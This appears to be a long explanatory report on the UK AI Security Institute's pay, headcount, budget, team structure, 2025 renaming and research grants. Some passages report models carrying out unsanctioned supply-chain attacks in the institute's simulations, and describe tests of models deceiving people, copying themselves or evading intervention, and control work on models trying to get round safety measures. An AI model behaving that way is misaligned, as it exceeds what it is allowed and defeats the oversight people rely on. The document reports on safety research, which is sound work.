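### Attempts to raise the limit

The institute was also working on pay for everyone else. In July 2026 it advertised for someone to develop proposals on senior pay, the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches". The AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* advert describes these as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer, but contains no proposed figure. The September advert still listed £145,000 as the top level, so any change had not yet reached new recruits. The institute writes that "most offers" fall within the range, which already leaves room for a few outside it.

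The job of improving the researchers' pay came with a salary of £44,620.

### What it offers besides money

The institute's main attraction for a researcher is access to models before their release, with plenty of computing power to study them. Academics rarely get this, and employees of AI companies usually get it only for their own company's models. The institute's staff can compare several companies' models and look for weaknesses they share. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter, told The Stack in 2023 that technical people sometimes avoid government because they might not get to work with the latest technology, but at the institute access to that technology should be a reason to join.

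But the institute cannot guarantee this access. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the institute, though it gave comparable American organisations access. This was reportedly the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review frontier models in future. The White House's request to other laboratories followed within weeks, so a researcher who joins mainly for access to the models is taking a risk.

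The institute also offers freedom, telling candidates that they can pursue risky research ideas "without product pressure", publish their work and collaborate with outsiders. It has no product to sell, so it has less reason than a company to discourage research that makes a model look bad. But it keeps much of its work private for security reasons, and it promises "opportunities to publish" rather than a right to do so. A university would give a researcher more freedom to publish, but probably not the same access to models.

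The institute also offers influence. It advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and there is some evidence that ministers listen. On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the warning alongside the institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. Few researchers anywhere see their conclusions reach a head of government so directly. But Burnham may not get the agreement, and a junior engineer may have little to do with it or with the conclusions that reach him.

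The practical benefits are good but not exceptional. Staff get at least 25 days' holiday, five days a year for learning, and money for courses and conferences. The May advert asked for at least nine working days a fortnight, with three days a week in the London office.

The "tour of duty" need not last long. The government expected the chief research officer to stay for at least one year and the director for three, though neither period was binding. A short stay makes low pay easier to accept. A hypothetical engineer who could earn £300,000 at a company but joins the institute at level 7 would give up £310,000 before tax over two years. That is a large sum, but much less than a whole career in government would cost. The engineer might also recover some of it later. O'Shea pointed out that security clearance makes people more valuable to their next employer, and experience of testing several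 companies' models probably does too.

### What recruits gave up

The best-documented sacrifice is Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake, which was unrelated to the salary scale. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. The Star reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much.

Hogarth's loss would be smaller than that ratio suggests, because companies issue new shares when they raise money, which would have diluted his stake. Neither the size of his stake nor the price at which he sold it is public, but even a modest holding could have made him very rich. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he told the New York Times. He called the choice "expensive" but thought it was right, because he believes government has a role in making the technology go well.

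Recruits who own shares in an AI company presumably face a similar problem. Joining may cost them the future growth of those shares as well as some of their salary.

Xander Davies came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and was leading the institute's red team at 25. At a large company, someone of that age would be less likely to run a team whose findings go to several of the leading laboratories. The institute tells candidates that talented people will "own important problems early". For a young researcher, early responsibility may be worth more than a few years of higher pay.

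### Whether the pay is fair

The clearest argument against the allowance is the pay gap it creates inside the institute. The strategy lead's salary of £54,415 is close to a level 5 researcher's base salary, but with the allowance the researcher earns about twice as much. The strategy lead needs a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, and without people who have it the research might never reach a minister. A level 5 researcher may also earn more than the director, whose salary range started at £100,000.

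The defence of the allowance is that it pays for a scarce skill, while civil service grades mainly reward responsibility. The government can hire a strategy lead for £54,415, but it could not hire many frontier AI researchers at that salary. The Civil Service Commission accepted that these researchers are among "the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields". Other parts of government also pay outside the normal scales for similar reasons. The official salary list shows the chief executive of UK Export Finance on £280,000 to £284,999, with a special allowance, and the head of the military's equipment agency on at least £300,000. These exceptions are mostly for senior managers, though, and the institute is unusual in giving large allowances to junior staff. At the bottom of level 3, the allowance is still 39 per cent of pay.

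An allowance also costs the government less than a higher grade because it doesn't count towards the pension. If the whole £145,000 counted, a level 7 researcher would cost about £20,400 more a year. Because the allowance is separate, the government can also shrink it as base salaries rise, as it did in 2026, without changing anyone else's pay.

On balance, the defence seems right about the researchers' pay, because the institute would otherwise have had hardly any researchers. It is less convincing about their colleagues. Experienced policy and operations staff who understand AI are also scarce and wanted by companies, but they get no technical allowance.

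### Whether it is enough

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News. The MPs urged the next government to keep empowering the institute to hire the people it needed. Since then the institute has kept attracting researchers from the leading companies, although its salaries have not risen with prices. Some good people will therefore accept the pay, but the institute does not appear to publish what share of its offers candidates turn down.

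Pay seems to be a problem for the institute. It made pay and retention top priorities in July 2026, which suggests that recruitment was not easy, and the government offered £230,000 for a chief research officer, presumably because it doubted that £145,000 would attract one. The difficulty probably depends on seniority. Somebody leaving the Turing or a postdoctoral job will usually get a rise. Experienced researchers at frontier companies, whom the institute would find hardest to replace, face a large cut and will come only if the mission, the models or the influence makes up for it.

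Raising the limit would not cost much. Paying 20 senior researchers £200,000 instead of £145,000 would add £1.1 million a year before employer's national insurance. Pension costs would not rise if the whole increase were paid as an allowance. The Star puts the institute's government funding at £360 million. It would probably be harder to explain to the rest of the civil service why 20 people who may not manage anyone should earn more than a permanent secretary.

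## How the institute grew and how large it is

The institute is still small, so a raise for 20 senior researchers would reach a large share of its scientific staff. In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had "over a 100 technical staff". The June 2026 job adverts for the institute's two leaders gave a total of about 200 staff.

### Headcount

Most published figures are rounded, and they cover different groups of people. In February 2024, Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, gave a figure of roughly 200 officials in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That figure combined the institute with DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, which handled matters such as regulation and strategy. The 200 in the 2026 adverts covers the institute alone, so comparing the two figures would make it look as if the institute had not grown.

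| Date | Number | Who it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Taskforce researchers | DSIT |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| 19 February 2024 | About 200 | The institute and the AI Policy Directorate together | Bhatti |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical team | AI Security Institute |
| End of 2024 | 50–60 | Target for the technical team, set in February 2024 | Hogarth |
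| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | "Employees" | The Star |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff | Adverts for the institute's leaders |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | DSIT |
| October 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |

It is unclear whether the institute met its target for 2024. Between February and May it added at least eight technical people, or a little over two a month. At that pace it would have finished the year just short of 50, so it needed to hire slightly faster. In May it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to hire more people. The office may have helped, but it did not shift recruitment away from London, where all eight posts on the institute's job board were based in October 2026.

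The AI Security Institute's technical team grew from just over 30 people in May 2024 to over 100 about two years later, a net gain of roughly three people a month. That rate is approximate because "over 100" could mean 101 or 150. The institute used the same phrase in June and October 2026, although its home page also said it was "scaling quickly". It is also slow to update its website. In January 2026 its blog page still gave the May 2024 figure of "over 30 technical staff".

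The Star's figure of "roughly 100 employees" doesn't fit the other figures for 2026. The AI Security Institute lists its technical staff separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total must be well above 100. The newspaper most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the total. It might instead have left out people on secondment, but they would have to make up about half the organisation to explain the gap. The best estimate for mid-2026 is therefore a little over 100 technical staff and somewhat under 100 others.

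These figures are headcounts. A full-time-equivalent figure, which counts two half-time employees as one, would better reflect how much work the institute can do. The difference between the two measures was probably larger in 2023, when the Taskforce relied on professors who kept their university posts. It is also unclear whether the totals include secondees and contractors.

### Budget

The government has announced money for the institute several times, and some of the sums overlap.

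| Amount | When it became public | Years covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | April 2023 | From 2023; end date unclear | Probably part of the £360 million |
| £66 million | In DSIT's research budget | 2025–26 | Probably part of the £360 million |
| £240 million | June 2025 | 2026–27 to 2029–30, at £60 million a year | Probably part of the £360 million |
| £360 million | May 2026 | Unclear | Probably a total of earlier sums |
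| £120 million | October 2026 | Unclear | Additional to existing funding |

DSIT set out the annual figures in its research and development plans to 2029–30. The same £240 million has appeared in at least three announcements. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in June 2025 as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. It appeared again in DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, and in its accounts of July 2026 DSIT called it "continued investment" from a research budget of £58.5 billion.

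The settlement cut the institute's budget by 9 per cent in April 2026, from £66 million to £60 million, although ministers presented it as an investment. The budget was then due to stay flat for four years. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025–26. In June 2026 the institute was still advertising "£66m in funding per financial year".

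The £360 million is harder to explain because The Star did not say which years it covered. The budgets for 2025–26 to 2029–30 add up to £306 million. The other £54 million may be what the institute spent before April 2025, which would make £360 million a total for 2023 to 2030. The £240 million and the new £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this is probably a coincidence, because The Star published its figure five months before the extra money was announced.

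The Treasury announced that extra money on 24 October 2026, shortly before the Budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it will pay for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If it also had to cover the current year, the increase would be £30 million a year, which would still more than reverse the cut.

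Other large sums often mentioned with the institute are not part of its budget. It has "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of computing power, but that is the value of national programmes that other researchers use too. The October package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities, but the Treasury listed both separately from the institute. The lab will also get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

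### How the research teams are organised

The AI Security Institute's job board is the clearest guide to its structure because it groups vacancies by team. On 12 October 2026 the board had eight listings, but four were only invitations to express interest.

| Part of the institute | What it works on | Listing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks: Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team | Hacking, and AI that acts by itself | Expression of interest |
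| Risks: Chem/Bio | Chemical and biological weapons | Senior software engineer |
| Solutions: Alignment | Making AI behave as intended | Leader for work on the risks of AI agents |
| Solutions: Red Team | Attacking safeguards and other safety measures | Researcher or engineer for alignment |
| Human Influence | How AI affects people's views and choices | Engineering lead |
| Core Technology | Technology for the institute | Expression of interest |
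| Research Unit (General) | Control and forensics for AI agents | Expression of interest |
| Across the institute | Research leadership | Expression of interest from research directors |

The split between "Risks" and "Solutions" reflects how the institute's work has widened. In February 2024, Hogarth described four areas of testing: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Research on fixing the problems came later, and by 2026 it had its own branch.

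The red team has at least three groups, which work on alignment, misuse and control. The institute was hiring for the misuse group and, through its *Control Red Team* advert, for the control group. Applications for both closed on 30 September.

### Whether it is one of the largest employers of safety researchers

Official claims about the institute's size have become bolder. *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), a minister's written answer from July 2025, described it as "one of the world's largest teams dedicated to AI security". By September 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling itself "the world's largest and best-funded team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks". Its careers page makes a more limited claim, describing the "best-resourced public-interest research team focused on AI security".

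The institute looks largest when compared with other government bodies. The Star reports that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller and will receive about $10 million this year. At the exchange rate the newspaper used, the institute's £60 million is worth about $80 million, eight times as much. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies, though China's may be hard to measure from outside. A bigger budget does not bring more power, as the American agencies got to review new models first in September 2026.

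The institute is also larger than the best-known independent evaluators. METR (formerly ARC Evals, a partner of the Taskforce) and Apollo Research each had a few dozen staff at most in 2025. Both have probably grown since, but they would have had to grow very quickly to match the institute's staff of 200.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both employ people who work on alignment, on how models function internally and on tests for dangerous abilities, as well as people who protect their products from misuse. Neither appears to publish a regular headcount that separates these groups, which makes their safety staff difficult to compare with the institute's. But a company with 4,000 employees would match the institute's 100 technical staff if only one in 40 worked on safety.

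The ranking therefore depends on who counts as a safety researcher.

| Who counts | Size of the institute | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on alignment and control | 25–40, if they are a quarter to two-fifths of 100 technical staff | Behind Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and perhaps close to METR |
| All technical staff working on serious risks from AI | Over 100 | Ahead of METR and Apollo; the two companies could be on either side |
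| All staff, including policy and operations | About 200 | Ahead of METR and Apollo, but probably behind the companies if their policy and product safety staff count too |

The range of 25 to 40 is an assumption, but the true number must be well below 100, because the strict definition excludes the work on hacking, biology and persuasion, and much of the engineering. These are large parts of the institute's work, and arguably the ones a government most needs.

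"One of the largest" is therefore fair under the wider definitions. "The largest" is probably true of governments and may be true of all organisations that don't build frontier models themselves. There is no good evidence that it is true of all employers.

### What limits growth

The Star called recruiting "a challenge" for the institute in May 2026, and in September a post urging people to join reportedly described hiring as the bottleneck. A rough calculation suggests that money is not the main limit. If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 on average and 100 others earned £55,000, they would cost about £22 million a year including pensions and employer's national insurance, a little over a third of the institute's £60 million budget. Doubling the technical staff would cost another £14 million.

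The institute must also pay for things such as computing power, contractors and grants, so it could not spend everything left over on salaries. But the October money should remove most of the remaining doubt. On the same assumptions, an extra £40 million a year would pay for nearly 280 more technical staff, far more than the institute has ever hired in a year.

Turnover makes it harder for the institute to grow. If people stay for two years on average, as the length of many contracts implies, a team of 100 has to recruit 50 people a year just to stay the same size. To grow by another 35, its average annual gain since May 2024, it would have to hire about 85. Existing researchers also have to spend time assessing candidates.

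The vacancies suggest that senior people are the scarcest. Of the four definite jobs on the October board, two were for leaders and one was for a senior engineer. The institute was also looking for possible research directors after Irving and Gal left their posts. It can't easily take on dozens of junior researchers without people to decide what they should work on and check the results. The institute's pay limit also matters most for senior researchers.

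On 23 November, however, a month after the Treasury announced the extra money, the AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles, only a vacancy for an engineer to look after workplace technology. An employer held back only by a lack of good applicants would normally keep advertising, so something else was probably limiting growth, for a few weeks at least. The institute may have been working through the applications from September, or relying on expressions of interest, which do not count as open roles. Its new leaders may also have been deciding how to use the money, and the move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office could have slowed the approval of new posts.

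The institute also shows signs of strain outside research. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute was changing both government department and director at the time, so the delay may have been temporary. But it will probably receive more parliamentary requests as it becomes better known, and hiring more red-teamers will not help it answer them.

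The government's other plans could also make hiring harder. The AI Biosecurity Lab will need people who understand both biology and AI, and the new cyber centre will need people who can use AI to find security flaws. The institute already struggles to recruit such people, and may now have to compete for them with other publicly funded bodies as well as companies.

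## The change of name from Safety to Security in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The institute's work on alignment and on loss of human control grew afterwards, though critics had taken the new name to mean that the government was giving up on AI safety. It lost its remit to study bias, on which it had published little in the previous year. Many of its present staff joined after the change of name.

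### What Kyle announced

Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, described the staff as scientists "squarely focused on rigorous research into the most serious emerging risks". He named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. The staff would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He also announced some practical changes:

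- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its subjects would be the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.
- The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses.
- It would take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public.

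Ten days later Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a written statement headed "AI Security Institute". He said the name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that it matched what the public would expect the body to be called. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. In both documents he repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

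*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that announced the renaming, also announced an agreement with Anthropic. A new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, negotiated the agreement, under which the two sides would explore how AI could improve public services and help scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped government agencies would use its assistant, Claude, and said the company would keep working with the institute on testing. The government was therefore looking for ways to use a model that its own institute was testing for faults. According to Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, the government later signed broader agreements with OpenAI and Cohere too, and all three agreements include commitments to work with the institute.

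### Whether the priorities had always been the same

Weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the start, as Kyle said, but so had bias. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the first things the institute would probably test for, and stated that "both AI safety and security are in scope". Downing Street's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

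The institute's staff did some of this work. In AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), they described repeating an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images and finding that newer models made better pictures but still stereotyped people. They also devised a test of their own, in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. They kept the teenager's interests the same and changed the parents' occupations. For a teenager who liked French and history, the recommendations were:

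| Recommended career | Affluent parents | Less affluent parents |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat | 93% | 13% |
| Historian | 4% | 74% |

This test is a good example of what the institute gave up. It measured a harm that could affect someone's earnings, and it needed no secret information.

But the institute was already moving away from research on bias. In the same document, its staff said their next studies of society would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. The AISI blog index has no entry about bias between that document and the renaming. *Our First Year*, the November 2024 review by the institute's two leaders, Ilott and Leung, mentioned AI's "impacts on society" and its power to persuade and manipulate, but not discrimination.

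Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but referred in the same sentence to a "renewed focus". Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director by the end of that year, wrote more directly that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name".

### The research before and after

In May 2025 the institute published AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which is the best document to compare with the plans of 2023 and 2024.

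| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority from the start | Still a priority, with the details kept secret |
| Cyber-attacks | A priority from the start | Still a priority, with more than 80 automated tests by May 2025 |
| Other crime | No separate team | A criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Tests of whether models could deceive people, copy themselves or evade intervention | More of these tests, and a team working on ways to control misaligned models |
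| Alignment | Mainly through research on safety cases | A separate team, and funding for outside researchers |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the work on society | A separate area, called human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Part of the work on society | A new area for 2025, called societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | An early priority, with two studies described in February 2024 | Outside the remit |

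A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In August 2024 the institute announced that it would sketch safety cases for future models, focusing on loss of control. This research was therefore under way six months before the name changed.

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after the Munich announcement, the institute said in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that it would "scale-up" its research on solutions and was hiring for its alignment and control teams. By May the autonomous systems team had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The control team was imitating the code and computer systems of AI companies to see whether safety measures would stop a model that was trying to get round them. The alignment team was looking for ways to keep AI systems honest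 "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", meaning from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Later that year the institute launched a fund for outside alignment research, which had £27 million by February 2026.

The renaming probably did not cause this growth. Four weeks is too short to plan several teams, and Geoffrey Irving, who led the alignment work, had joined the previous year. But the institute did continue with its existing plans after the change, even those about superintelligence, which might seem furthest from ordinary national security.

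The wording of the institute's job adverts changed less than its name. In June 2024, AISI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) said the institute would assess the "societal impacts" of AI systems. In May 2025, AISI's *Research Manager* (2025) said the institute focused on "risks with security implications", and listed weapons, cyber-attacks, crime and "the possibility of loss of control". The 2025 advert still described the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of "the safety of advanced AI systems", the same wording Ilott and Leung had used before the renaming. On GOV.UK, the AI Security Institute now describes its subject as "the risks posed by advanced AI".

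### A retreat to please Washington and industry

The renaming came at the end of a bad week for advocates of AI safety. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the new name as part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump.

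Meyer also reported that the institute no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI "running amok". That was wrong, but the government had encouraged the mistake. Its press release named weapons, cyber-attacks and crime but not loss of control, and Meyer's article first appeared the evening before the speech in which Kyle called loss of control "catastrophic".

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, expressed the same fear in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It thought the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The comparison is a good argument against studying only such harms, but the institute did not adopt that policy.

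There is no public evidence that the US government asked for the new name. But Kyle's remarks suggest he wanted to reassure American companies, since he praised them for taking the lead on security and promised that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

The better evidence of a retreat is that Kyle did not mention a statutory footing for the institute in the speech, the statement or the letter. Ilott and Leung had written in November 2024 that the government planned to provide one, which they called critical to the institute's "power and independence". The institute still has no legal power to make a company submit a model, and a company would have had far more reason to object to such a power than to the word "safety". But Kyle did not explain the omission, so it is a guess whether he made it for Washington, for the companies or because of the parliamentary timetable.

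Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on cyber risks for the Taskforce while at Trail of Bits, was worried about the institute's independence. In a statement for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could make frontier AI look ready for military use when it was not, and called for testing "insulated from industry partnerships". The institute's testing has never been insulated in that way because it depends on the companies for access. It still publishes findings that embarrass them. In September 2026 the institute reported on its blog that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of the institute's tests. These reports do not resolve Khlaaf's concern about defence,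 because outsiders cannot see the results that Britain shares only with its allies.

### A narrowing that left out social harms

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, objected to what the new remit excluded. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, welcomed action on crime but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias, according to a statement quoted in Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He also asked who would study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

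The critics were right about bias. Kyle replied that his department dealt with it elsewhere, but nothing he described involved testing unreleased frontier models for discrimination. The institute was the obvious body to do that because it already had access to the models.

The institute did more on other social harms than its critics expected. Its new work on societal resilience covers the labour market, overreliance on AI and the mass spread of AI-generated content. In September 2025 it published a large study of people using chatbots for political information, and in December it published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. In February 2026 it published a pilot study of AI and productivity at work. But the environment is not among the six areas of risk in the 2025 agenda, and inequality has no area of its own.

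### A change of label

Some people thought the name mattered little. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, did not mind a new "title above the door" as long as the work continued. Hogarth said the institute's focus had been on security "from the start".

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, agreed that little had changed and regretted it. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the rebranding "achieves little" because the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

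A more favourable version of this view is that the new name protected the research. By early 2025 "safety" had become a politically awkward word. According to the Center for AI Policy, some people thought it included emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue" in America. The institute's American counterpart and the international network of such bodies have since dropped the word from their names. A minister could more easily justify funding for work on weapons and hackers to the Treasury, and the alignment team could continue under the same heading.

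This is plausible, but the next spending review still cut the institute's annual budget slightly, and nobody can know what the budget would have been under the old name. Kyle never gave protection as a reason for the new name, though a minister would be unlikely to announce such a motive.

### The effect on recruitment

There is no public record of anyone resigning over the name change. Rumman Chowdhury, the Taskforce's best-known recruit on social harms, had left a year earlier. Irving stayed until 2026 and wrote on naml.us that he was leaving for family reasons and that the institute was his favourite job so far. He thought the room for useful government action had seemed to shrink for a time before it "expanded enormously", but he did not connect this with the renaming.

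The lack of public comment on the new name proves little, because civil servants seldom explain in public why they leave, and people who decided not to apply left no record. The best evidence of whom the name attracted or put off would be figures on applications by field, which the institute does not appear to have published.

The AI Security Institute's job adverts show whom it wanted to recruit. In May 2025 its alignment team included specialists in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and the team's new manager would help to recruit more of them. The institute also continued to advertise for an engineer to study societal impacts. For its *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*, it sought people from fields such as psychology and cognitive science with a "demonstrable interest in the societal impacts of AI". Social scientists could therefore still find work there,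 but specialists in algorithmic discrimination would have had little reason to apply.

The institute's job adverts do not suggest that closer ties with the defence and security services made vetting stricter for everyone. Their general wording on vetting was the same in May 2025 and in July 2026, when the institute published *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. Some posts require more than the usual checks. The security engineer needed security clearance and would normally have to have lived in Britain for five years. For a chemical and biological research post, advertised as *Research Scientist*, the institute could accept only people eligible for developed vetting, which it said was "largely restricted to UK nationals".

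These demands probably come from the work rather than the name. DSIT had argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests related to national security, because such tests require "access to very sensitive knowledge". The nationality rules, meanwhile, had loosened by May 2025, when the institute told applicants for the alignment post that it might hire people from any country.

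## How research grants extend the institute's reach

Looser nationality rules don't help the institute recruit people who don't want to move. An economist with a chair at Yale, someone building up a research group in Edinburgh or someone running a small company is unlikely to leave for a two-year civil service contract in London. The institute can still pay them to work on its problems where they are, and it has opened three grant schemes since 2024. Grants avoid much of what makes hiring hard. Recipients stay on their employer's payroll, so the £145,000 limit does not apply, and the checks on applicants cover legal status, finances and fraud rather than years of residence in Britain.

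There is also a scientific case for paying outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, AI companies are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but they have no such advantage in many other kinds of work, where it helps to have independent teams starting from different assumptions. AISI staff wrote on the forum LessWrong that they had deliberately chosen topics that AI safety researchers underrate.

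### The three schemes

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Total money | At most £4 million for the 20 awards | £5 million | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | Usually £50,000–£1 million |
| Who could apply | Organisations in the UK, with foreign partners allowed | Universities and non-profits in any country | Universities, non-profits, companies and independent researchers in any country |
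| Outside partners | UK Research and Innovation, which ran the assessment | None named | 15 governments, companies, charities and investors |
| Applications | Over 300 | Not published | Over 800 |
| Awards | 20 | Not published | 60 |

The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on protecting the places where people use AI, such as hospitals, banks and transport, rather than on the models themselves. AISI first announced the grants in May 2024, in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, and applications opened in October. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, ministers promised the first awards for February 2025, and the institute named the winners in April, eleven months after the first announcement.

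Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the selection. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, and a panel chaired by Siân John of the security company NCC Group then judged those on merit and likely impact. The institute made the final choice, and about one applicant in 15 succeeded. The winning projects ranged from AI agents in judicial decisions to training for workers in unions. The institute was therefore still funding research on social harms two months after critics of its new name feared it would stop. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) mentioned a second phase, but there is no sign that it has opened.

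The Challenge Fund came three weeks after the change of name, and the UK government presented it as a way to strengthen national security. It covered subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Applicants could apply at any time until the fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website. AISI allowed itself up to 12 weeks for the first decision, four to six weeks for staff to help improve the proposal, and up to 12 more for the final decision. It normally paid only after it had approved a report on the finished project. A small non-profit may not be able to cover a project's costs for a year, as a university can.

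The institute does not appear to have published the names or number of Challenge Fund recipients. If it spent the full £5 million, it made between 25 and 100 awards.

In November 2024, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty, closer to a prize than a grant, to outsiders who devised new tests for dangerous abilities.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is by far the largest of the schemes and the only one with many outside backers. The UK government announced it on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million in funding, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital. The other early backers included Anthropic, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI safety institute and two British public research funders. OpenAI,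 Microsoft and the Australian government joined later. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million that the fund gained between its launch and February 2026.

Applicants had six weeks to send in a short proposal. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* counts more than 800 of these, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The selection then went like this:

1. Institute researchers, called research sponsors, judged the short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They let 101 through.
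2. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its plan and budget with a sponsor.
3. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications. Leaving the sponsors out was sensible, since they had just spent a month helping the applicants.
4. A selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects got money.

Only about one in eight proposals passed the first stage, but more than half of those were then funded. The first stage therefore gave the institute's own staff more influence over the result than the independent panel had.

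The average award was about £450,000. If the whole £27 million paid for researchers at £100,000 a year each, including overheads, it would fund 270 years of work, about as much as the institute's technical staff do in two and a half years. Some of the money will go on other things, but the grants still fund a lot of research for a body that has trouble hiring, and other organisations are paying part of the cost.

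Running the grants does, however, take up alignment researchers' time, which is the institute's scarcest resource. They looked after 101 shortlisted teams for a month, and the sponsors then typically hold monthly calls with the winners. Grants reduce the institute's need to hire junior researchers more than its need to hire senior ones.

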